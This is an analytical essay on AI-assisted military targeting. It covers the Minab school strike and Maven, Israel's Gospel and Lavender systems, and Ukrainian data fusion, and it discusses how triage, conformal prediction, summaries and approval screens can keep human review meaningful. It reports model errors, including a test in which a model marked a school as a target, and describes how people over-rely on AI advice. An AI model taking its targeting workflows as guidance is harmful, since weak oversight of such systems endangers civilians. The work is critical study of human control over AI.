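Bad data is also the easiest of the three explanations to defend, because if the record had been correct, the school would not have been on the list, no matter how fast the staff worked or how much they trusted Maven. The other two explanations try to explain why nobody caught the error.

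Pace can't fully explain the error, because analysts reviewed the building several times in peacetime and still left the record unchanged. But pace does affect how often people die because of bad records. Suppose that one record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 50 listed targets will probably hit no such building, while a force that strikes 1,000 will hit two on average, even if it checks each target just as carefully. Software that makes a list of 1,000 targets manageable can therefore increase harm even if it makes no mistakes. Commanders still decide how much of that capacity to use.

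Reliance on software is the factor with the weakest evidence. To show that it mattered, investigators would have to find a check that staff normally made but skipped because they thought Maven was doing it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg implied that something like this happened, but the published accounts do not name the check. The unreleased report may name it.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

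Israel's military used AI to prepare targets in Gaza more than two years before Minab, and the dispute over that use concerns people as well as buildings. Its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender reportedly marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups.

The Israeli military has boasted that a "target factory" working around the clock completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, or about 440 a day, according to Just Security. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had then produced 100 in a day. In just over two months, Israel attacked about 25,000 targets, more than four times as many as in earlier Gaza wars. The air force would run out of targets in those wars, Just Security notes, but faster production removed that limit.

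Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They told him the system rated Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled those of known fighters, and marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 percent of the identifications correct. After that, officers could treat the list much like an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

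At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those people were not fighters. Checking for a man's voice can catch only a few of these errors, such as when an operative had given his phone to a woman. It would miss a fighter's male relative, a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a fighter, all of whom the officers said the system confused with militants.

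The military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that this was not a list of people approved for attack and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts can be partly true, because the officers described what they did and the military mostly described what its rules require. Six anonymous accounts can't establish how common 20-second reviews were. The military could answer that question by publishing records of how long analysts spent on each case and how many they rejected, but it has not done so.

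Gaza also shows why it is hard to blame software alone for civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Strikes under such an order would have killed many civilians even if the list of fighters had contained no errors.

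Israel's army argues that its systems make strikes more precise. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* replies that faster warfare has also meant faster killing of civilians, though it accepts that AI was not the only cause. Both claims could be true, because each strike could land closer to its intended target while more strikes and more permissive rules increase the total number of civilians killed.

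### Fused data in Ukraine

Ukrainian operators more often use fused data to find military equipment near a front line. Their Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, ground sensors and other units on a shared digital map. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that Avengers, a program that analyses video for Delta's users, was spotting up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That would be more than 600,000 a year, far more than Russia has, so the figure must include many sightings of the same vehicles and is a poor measure of how many separate targets the software finds.

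OCHI, a Ukrainian system that Reuters described in December 2024, collected video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder said he first built it to show commanders the feeds of all nearby crews side by side. This automates only a little, since commanders still interpret the video themselves, but it lets them compare feeds when crews disagree, for example if one crew reports a tank where another is filming an empty field.

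At a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany, American and Ukrainian officers reviewed Russian forces each morning and chose priorities. Intelligence staff then combined several data streams to locate them and passed the coordinates to Ukraine. Adam Entous reported in the New York Times in 2025 that the Americans avoided the word "target" and called these locations "points of interest". The name let officials say truthfully that they had not passed on targets. It also makes it less clear who identified the target, because each side can regard the other as responsible.

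Ukrainian gunners often have a drone watching the target as they fire, so they can see the place minutes before the strike, which the Minab reviewers apparently could not. That should expose many outdated records. But evidence from Ukraine can't show whether the same software would spare civilians elsewhere, because most civilians have left the areas closest to the front, and it is far easier to recognize an armoured vehicle from the air than to tell what a building is currently used for.

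### How accurate is the recognition software?

Maven's first models did badly in unfamiliar conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book on the project, puts their detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and at times below 10 percent. In the later recognition test, the software scored about 60 percent and the analysts 84 percent. There seem to be no newer public figures that allow the same comparison.

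Even a current figure would reveal little about a case like Minab, where the difficulty was knowing what the building was for, not detecting it.

In November 2026 Vals, a company that tests AI models, asked several models to mark military targets in satellite pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025. In the pictures, a wall separates the school from the base. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said today's leading systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

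The test does not show what caused the strike, and its scoring was strict. It counted any box that covered the school as a failure, so a model may have failed for imprecision if it drew one large box around the whole base. Models told to find targets may also mark doubtful buildings that they would have left out if asked which ones were civilian. Still, fresh pictures did not prevent the error in this test, which weakens the claim, reported by Semafor, that AI would probably not have made the analysts' mistake.

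Correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the US raid in Syria in October 2019 that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

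If his account is true, the software worked as its designers intended. It found a vehicle, and people then had to decide whether it was a threat. Without Maven, they might not have noticed the vehicle at all. Each extra detection requires someone to make another judgment about identity in the middle of a raid. That doesn't make detection harmful in general, since the next vehicle might carry fighters.

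### Does AI-prepared targeting reduce civilian harm?

Supporters have a plausible case that AI could reduce civilian harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study by the research organisation CNA, drew on thousands of incidents to identify how military operations harm civilians. In one, a pilot connected a report of a threat with the wrong location and struck civilians and friendly troops. Software that compares the reported position with the pilot's aim point might catch such a mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports similar hopes, but also the view that technology can't replace professional judgment.

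CNA's method can identify errors that a tool might prevent, but it can't show how many the tool would prevent in use, or whether commanders would respond to better information by striking more often.

Shabibi's study, a collaboration between The Intercept and Airwars, looks at what happened after Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars collects reports of alleged US strikes and counts the minimum number of civilians killed. Bot Mutiny gives the figures for the two years on each side of that date:

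| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated from the first two. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

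The increase in strikes is more certain than the other changes. One in 7 of 64 strikes is about nine, and 1 in 5 of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. A few very deadly strikes could also change the number of deaths per strike.

Other changes make it even harder to infer a cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. Public counts of US strikes in Somalia had already more than doubled from 2016 to 2017, although Maven was present only for the last month of 2017. The looser rules alone could explain much of the rise.

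The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and says it is almost impossible to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. Its headline states only that deaths rose when the military introduced AI, but many readers will probably take this as a claim that AI caused the rise. Still, Somalia provides no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Strikes increased by a factor of 2.4, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total unchanged.

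Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helps staff process large amounts of information while people keep the final authority over what to strike and when. At Minab, people apparently did have that authority, and they approved the strike. The officials' account of time pressure there fits poorly with CSIS's view that Maven speeds up decisions without losing rigor. But one disaster among more than 1,000 targets can't show that the rate of error rose, because nobody has published the rate for slower campaigns.

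A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI in the same war, under the same rules, but the US military does not seem able to do this. In early 2024 a Central Command official, Schuyler Moore, said publicly that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in the Middle East. Later that year the military judged it "more likely than not" that one of these strikes had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had contributed to that strike, a spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing". The comparison is also getting harder. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which leaves very few unaided strikes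 for comparison.

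## How can AI reduce the load without hiding doubt?

Any software that saves people work leaves most items unflagged, and users may take the lack of a flag as approval, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Designers have to make clear to users whether an unflagged item passed a check, could not be checked, or never went through one.

### Filtering, ranking and cueing

Filtering software discards items, ranking software puts them in order, and cueing software points to part of an image or document. Each reduces the work and hides a different kind of error.

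| Method | What the reviewer gets | Errors the reviewer is unlikely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Only the items that pass a test | A target, or a report that contradicts one, among the discards |
| Ranking | Every item, in order | Anything below the point where time runs out |
| Cueing | The whole picture, with marks on it | An unmarked object beside a marked one |

*Drowning In Data* recommends using AI to screen incoming material so that only cases above preset relevance thresholds reach analysts. This saves the most work, but it can also remove evidence against a target. A report that a former barracks now houses a clinic mentions no weapons, so a program that searches for weapons may well score it as irrelevant.

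Staff can check a filter by reading a random sample of what it discards, but a sample is a weak test when targets are rare. If they read 300 discards and find no targets, they can be about 95 percent confident that targets make up less than 1 percent of the discards. There could still be nearly 100 targets among 10,000 discards.

Ranking doesn't delete anything, but an officer who has time for only 60 of 600 items never sees the other 540. A commander who sees only a list sorted by military value may also assume that the targets at the top are the best supported. Sorting by doubt instead puts the cases that most need a second look first.

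A ranking can also look orderly when it is not much better than chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a sepsis-warning program that hospitals were already using. On outside data, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Cueing leaves everything on the screen but changes where people look. In 1999 Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had volunteers search simulated terrain for military targets. Cues helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. A yellow box around a truck might distract an analyst from a playground next to it.

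### Handing doubtful cases to a person

In deferral, the software settles the cases in which its answer is reliable enough and hands the rest to a person. The simplest version uses a confidence threshold. Suppose the software is right with probability *p*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and a review costs *c*. A review that catches every error is worth its cost when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

The engineer C. K. Chow analyzed this trade-off in 1970. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the software should defer every case where *p* is below 99.9 percent. A thousand two-minute reviews take about 33 hours, and a strike on civilians is surely worse than 33 hours of work, so by this rule a designer would defer practically every lethal decision. Deferral can save much more effort at earlier steps, such as sorting images, where somebody can correct a mistake later.

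The rule also needs trustworthy probabilities. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the confidence estimates of AI classifiers "often dubious" because the classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence.

A fixed threshold also makes the reviewer's workload unpredictable. If 300 items arrive each hour and 8 percent fall below the threshold, the officer from the earlier queue example gets 24 an hour and can keep up. If smoke over the battlefield raises the share to 10 percent, the officer gets 30 an hour and the queue keeps growing. Designers can instead set a quota, such as sending the 24 least certain items for review each hour. This keeps the workload constant, but on a smoky day more doubtful items go through without review.

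A threshold ignores whether a person would do better than the software, and an officer may be just as likely to misread a blurred picture. *Learning to defer* tries to solve this by training the software on past answers from both the model and the experts, so that it can send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied a related method to past British breast-screening records. They estimated that it would reduce false positives by 25 percent and clinicians' workload by 66 percent without missing more cancers. To train such a system for targeting, a force would need many past cases in which it knew both the officer's answer and the truth. The officer's record would also have to predict how well they do at the end of a long shift.

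### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction shows uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels instead of a single label. A larger set means more uncertainty. Developers choose a coverage rate, for example 90 percent, which is the share of cases in which the set should contain the true label.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure for building prediction sets. Developers run a trained model on calibration images whose true labels they know. They score each image as 1 minus the probability the model gave the true label, so a high score means the model did badly. With 99 images and a 90 percent target, they take the 90th-lowest score. If it is 0.7, the set for each new image contains every label to which the model gives a probability above 0.3.

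Suppose the model then gives a new image probabilities of 0.55 for "launcher", 0.35 for "crane truck" and 0.10 for "bus". The set contains "launcher" and "crane truck", so the officer knows which two possibilities to tell apart. If the model gives "launcher" 0.95, the set contains only that label.

This works with any model, good or bad, as long as the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of situations.

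Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average. If 1 percent of objects are launchers, the software could leave "launcher" out of the set for every real launcher and still reach 90 percent coverage. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found a milder version of this with skin lesions, where overall coverage met the target but was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a system can also reach 90 percent by covering familiar kinds of input while systematically failing on unfamiliar ones.

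The method is least useful when there are only two labels, such as "military" and "civilian". Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a program can meet a 90 percent guarantee by returning both labels in 90 percent of cases and one wrong label in the rest, which makes every definite answer wrong. A force therefore shouldn't skip review just because the program returns a single label. Other methods can guarantee a level of accuracy for the most confident answers, but they may need thousands of labeled examples.

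### When the guarantee fails

Wartime data may differ from the calibration data in ways that break the guarantee. Suppose 80 percent of the calibration images are clear and 20 percent are smoky, and coverage is 95 percent on clear images and 70 percent on smoky ones. Average coverage is then 90 percent. If 70 percent of wartime images are smoky, average coverage drops to 77.5 percent, even though the software performs as before on each kind of image. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls short when more cases come from a harder group than during calibration.

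The size of the failure is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the next few months, and tested them on later data. The target was 90 percent coverage, but coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests for changed data detected a change in all eight tasks but could not distinguish the harmless cases from the disastrous ones.

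The models that relied heavily on one feature tended to fail worst. If a launcher detector did this, an enemy might need to change only that feature to fool it. But Lee's use of this reliance as a warning sign worked much less well for neural networks, the type of model usually used to analyse images, than for one family of models trained on tables of data.

Developers can restore some of the lost coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues did so on tissue images from new hospitals by recalibrating with 1,000 labeled images from those hospitals. In a war, somebody would have to label the new images by finding out what the objects in them really were, possibly while the enemy was changing its camouflage. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss of coverage without new labels, but their sets became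 larger, which leaves the person with more options to weigh.

### What happens to items nobody reviews?

Suppose that software labels 600 items and gets 24 of them (4 percent) wrong, and that half of those errors are among the 60 items with the lowest confidence scores. A careful officer can review those 60 in two hours and catch 12 errors, while reviewing all 600 would take 20 hours. The shorter review is a good use of time, but it leaves the other 12 errors among the 540 items that nobody has checked.

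Finding the remaining errors is much harder. In the first batch, one item in five was wrong, so the officer found an error about every ten minutes. If the remaining errors are spread evenly, one item in 45 is wrong and each error takes 90 minutes to find. An officer who checked 60 of the 540 items at random would have a 24 percent chance of finding no errors. The remaining errors also include those the software made with high confidence. A well-written but outdated record may easily be one of them, because nothing in the record looks doubtful.

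The system needs an explicit default for the 540 items. If it passes them on, 12 wrong items go forward with 528 correct ones. If it holds them, none go forward until somebody reviews them. For lethal action, a human-in-the-loop system has to hold them by default. A force can still weaken that default without changing the official rule, for example by letting an officer approve all 540 with one click.

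Holding items also delays 528 correct ones. Some of those launchers will fire or leave in the meantime, and air defences against incoming missiles often can't wait. Held items should return to a reviewer when new evidence arrives, and otherwise expire. If they pile up, somebody will eventually be tempted to clear the whole list at once.

Evidence that a site should be protected needs the opposite default. A note that a building may be a school should stay in force until somebody disproves it, even if nobody has had time to review it.

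### Displays that preserve disagreement

Instead of one fused symbol, a display can show conflicting claims separately and give each one a source and a date. In an invented example, software has nominated a warehouse as a weapons store:

| Claim | Source | Last observed | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters store rockets here | One informant, whose report three databases copied | 14 months ago | Expired 2 months ago |
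| Trucks arrive at night | Drone video | 9 hours ago | 3 hours from now |
| People collect food here on Fridays | An aid agency's public map | 5 days ago | 25 days from now |

An officer can see within seconds that the only evidence of rockets is old and comes from one person. A display that showed "weapons store, four sources" would hide both facts.

Expiry dates let software limit how long a record counts as support. An expired record should stay visible but stop counting until someone observes the site again. The date must change only after a new observation, or busy staff will renew hundreds of records without checking the sites.

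The display can also put rival explanations side by side. Here the night-time trucks fit both a weapons store and a food warehouse, so they don't help to decide between the two. Intelligence agencies have long taught a similar method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every explanation. The evidence for this method is poor. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported an experiment in which 50 intelligence analysts worked with or without it. Those who had learned the method didn't follow all the steps. The results on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, were mixed, and the method may even have increased errors.

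Software could at least preserve the person's own explanation. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes that the person first name a set of possible answers, which an algorithm then combines with the AI's assessment. The method includes safeguards against making the person's original set worse. If an officer wrote "food warehouse" before seeing the nomination, that possibility would be on record.

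### Automatic conflict alerts

An alert can warn staff when linked databases contradict each other. At Minab, this would have required a link between the target database and the tool that contained the analyst's note. Once the link exists, the main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 2 of 1,000 target records wrongly describe a civilian building as military, and an alert catches both but also goes off for 5 percent of the correct records. Staff would get about 52 alerts, of which only 2 would point to a real error.

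Checking the alerts at ten minutes each takes less than nine hours, which is worthwhile if it prevents two such strikes. But people who see 25 false alerts for every real one may stop reading them. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Armed forces could let alerts block a strike only for serious conflicts in the data, such as signs that the target may be a school or hospital, and require a fresh observation to clear them.

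*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI's risk score passed a set limit, the case went to a discussion meeting even if neither radiologist flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading. One likely advantage is that the radiologists formed their opinions independently of the software, so a disagreement with it was informative.

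### Do people use displayed uncertainty well?

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some got no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets with the same coverage. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, depending on the task. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three, but they did not always decide faster than people without help.

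The trial did not compare the sets with the model's single best answer, but *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) did, in a large online experiment. On easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with one answer or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially small ones, gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data. That is encouraging for wartime use, where unfamiliar images are common, although the volunteers were labeling ordinary pictures. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment. It also leaves open whether people notice changes in the data that a model misses, an ability that is one of the main reasons to keep them in the loop.

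More detailed information about uncertainty can weaken people's oversight of an AI. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways to show uncertainty in language models' answers. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations that an answer asserts made people less likely to open links or search the web. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

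The objection that more detail restores the overload is serious. If an officer has 45 seconds for a target and needs five seconds to read each claim with its source and date, nine claims take up all the time. Designers often hide details behind a click, but the 2026 experiment suggests that people may not click. It seems better to show conflicts and expired evidence immediately and hide only the evidence that agrees. The amount of text then depends on how much there is to doubt. If most targets contain conflicts, the display will still be crowded, and the officer will need more time per target.

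### Language-model summaries

Reading ten 200-word reports takes about eight minutes, so an operator may want a language model to summarize them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list automated summaries among the tools that decision support systems can offer.

Suppose that nine of ten reports describe a building as a command post, but seven of those nine repeat the same radio intercept. The tenth comes from a drone crew that saw children in the yard. A model writing a two-sentence summary will probably use what most of the reports have in common. "Reporting indicates that the building is a command post" describes nine reports fairly but gives readers no sign of the children. The model may also shorten "possibly a command post" to "a command post", which removes the uncertainty from a report it did include.

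Experiments have found that AI summaries can omit differences between sources and overstate findings. In 2024 Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues gave language models sets of ten news articles about the same event. GPT-4's summaries covered less than 40 percent of the information on which the articles differed. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. Several leading models turned limited findings into broader claims in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

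Two other studies from 2025 tested models on conflicting documents. Han Wang and colleagues mixed documents that supported different valid answers with false and irrelevant ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave a fully correct response only about a third of the time. The researchers then had separate AI agents, each assigned one document, debate the answer. This approach helped on other tests of conflicting evidence, but a large gap remained, particularly when the evidence was lopsided, as when one report disagrees with nine. Arie Cattan and colleagues found that models often handled conflicts between sources badly, but improved significantly when the prompt told them to reason about possible conflicts first.

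Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies. A force could test this by planting one dissenting report in each of many sets of its own documents and counting how often the summaries mention it. It could also have the model cite the reports behind each sentence of a summary, then use an ordinary program to list the reports that were never cited. In the example, that list would include the drone crew's report. This check can't detect a report that the summary cites but distorts, so someone would still need to read the originals before a strike.

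### The MASAI trial

The best controlled evidence on AI triage of consequential decisions comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which a program gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score but first read the images without the program's marks. They then saw marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 or higher. Examinations that the program failed to process got the standard double reading by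 default.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening.

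| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened. The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and it did show this.

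In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, about 7 percent of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, and these contained 85 percent of the cancers that screening found. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 contained only six cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, finding each of those six took about 100 hours of reading. A filter that discarded these examinations would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed all six cancers. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination.

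The trial took place at one centre with one AI program, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The researchers measured workload in readings rather than hours. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the AI's risk scores influence the radiologists, expecting them to be more alert when the risk was high. They found no rise in false positives, but warn that over-reliance could grow as people get used to the system.

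### From screening to war

Armed forces could copy much of the design. One person can still examine every case while software directs a second reviewer to the riskiest ones. Reviewers can look at an image before they see the software's marks, and cases the software can't process can go back to the normal procedure.

A positive finding has very different consequences in cancer screening and in strike decisions, though. When radiologists suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests, and most of the women recalled in MASAI did not have it. The military equivalent of a recall is another drone flight or a call to someone who knows the building. A force that used the same triage to approve strikes would skip the follow-up that makes false alarms tolerable in screening.

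MASAI's researchers also learned the correct diagnosis in most cases. They could count the interval cancers only because they had tissue samples, a cancer registry and two years of follow-up. Armed forces seldom get such feedback. They could run a similar trial in an exercise, where the organisers know the location of every vehicle, but that would show little about how well the system recognises civilians in a real town.

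Tumours also don't adapt to the scoring program, but an enemy who learned that low scores get only one reviewer would try to make launchers look like low-scoring objects. A force could respond by sending a random tenth of the low-scoring cases to a second reviewer. With that change, the program in MASAI would have cut the number of readings by about 40 percent instead of 44.

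## How can the approval step be arranged so that a person can refuse?

Radiologists in the MASAI trial could recall a woman for more tests whenever they had doubts. An officer who reviews targets may have a "reject" button but be unable to use it in practice. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

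### Conditions for a real decision

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes three tests of whether a person controls a strike. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommends the target and what it can't detect, such as the difference between a fighter with a weapon and a civilian with a shovel. The operator also needs enough time to assess whether the strike is legal, and must be free to dismiss a recommendation even when the system reports high confidence.

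In practice, this means a reviewer needs time, access to the evidence, competence, the authority to say no, and no penalty for delay. The approval button works just as well when any of these is missing:

| Condition | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Time | The officer has 45 seconds, but the evidence takes five minutes to read |
| Access to the evidence | The screen shows "weapons store, high confidence", and the officer has no account on the system that holds the informant's report |
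| Competence | The officer can open the radar image but never learned to read one |
| Authority to say no | The officer clicks "reject", and a superior sends the same target to a colleague |
| No penalty for delay | A display on the wall ranks officers by targets cleared per hour |

The design of the screen can also discourage refusal. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, a tired officer has a reason to approve. A force could require the explanation for approvals instead. It could also add a button that returns the target for more evidence, because an officer with only "approve" and "reject" has to call a target wrong to express doubt.

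*AI Enabled Decisions* (E-International Relations, 2022) argues that the steps before approval also shape the decision. A reviewer therefore needs the power to reopen those steps, for example by ordering a new image or asking which reports the software left out.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have people form their own opinion first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognized that ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. On the questions where the AI was wrong, the results were:

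| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 48% |

The delayed designs helped, but people who used them still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't specifically support answering first. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with the delayed designs (57 percent) as with the immediate suggestion (56 percent). Volunteers who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which suggests that a force shouldn't choose a design by asking its users which one they prefer.

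*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment in which professional pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. Of the eight pilots without AI, one chose Hanover without considering the traffic situation. Of the eight who saw an AI recommend Hanover, six did the same. Three pilots in the AI group set the recommendation aside to think for themselves, and two of them noticed the traffic problem, while none of the other five did. The groups were tiny, and the pilots who ignored the advice may simply have been more careful.

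Other research is mixed on whether people should make their own judgment before seeing advice. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice, while seeing the advice first makes people faster and more confident. One comparison it cites found no significant difference in accuracy. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered before they saw a language model's advice. The paper warns that showing the advice with the question can produce artificially high over-reliance. Maven's yellow boxes carry that risk because people see them before making their own judgment.

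The benefit can also disappear if the AI argues against the person's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who answered first and then read why their choice was worse than the AI's relied on wrong advice about as much as people who got an ordinary explanation. A language model that disputes each of the officer's refusals might have the same effect.

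People can also hold on to a bad first judgment. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice far from their initial view, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. If the drone crew in Uruzgan had already made up their minds, an early written judgment might have made them even harder to persuade.

An officer would judge a target before seeing the software's label, by looking at the images and reports and writing down what is there. But the officer would still know that the software had flagged the site, because only flagged sites are sent for review. A force could make this less certain by mixing in ordinary sites. Adding one for every nine flagged sites would increase the work by about 11 percent, though the officer could still correctly assume that most sites had been flagged.

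### Requiring a check of one fact

The approve button could stay locked until the officer enters a specific fact, such as the date of the latest image. Similar prompts in medicine include checklists and requests to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than educational courses did.

If the approval step at Minab had required an officer to type the date of the imagery, and the reported age is right, the officer would have had to enter a date about seven years old. That would have shown that the picture was old, but not that there was a playground in it. A question such as "Which feature most suggests civilian use?" is harder to answer without looking at the picture.

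Research on visual search suggests that such a question would help only partly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people pointed to the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The extra misses that rare targets normally cause disappeared. They returned in a later experiment, when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An officer might therefore notice the playground and still dismiss it.

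At 30 seconds each, checking 1,000 nominations takes a little over eight hours. Somebody will eventually propose that software fill in the date to save those hours, which would make the check worthless. The check also fails if officers copy the date of the file instead of the date of the image, or if an old date has no consequence, and it catches only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

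### A second reviewer with separate sources

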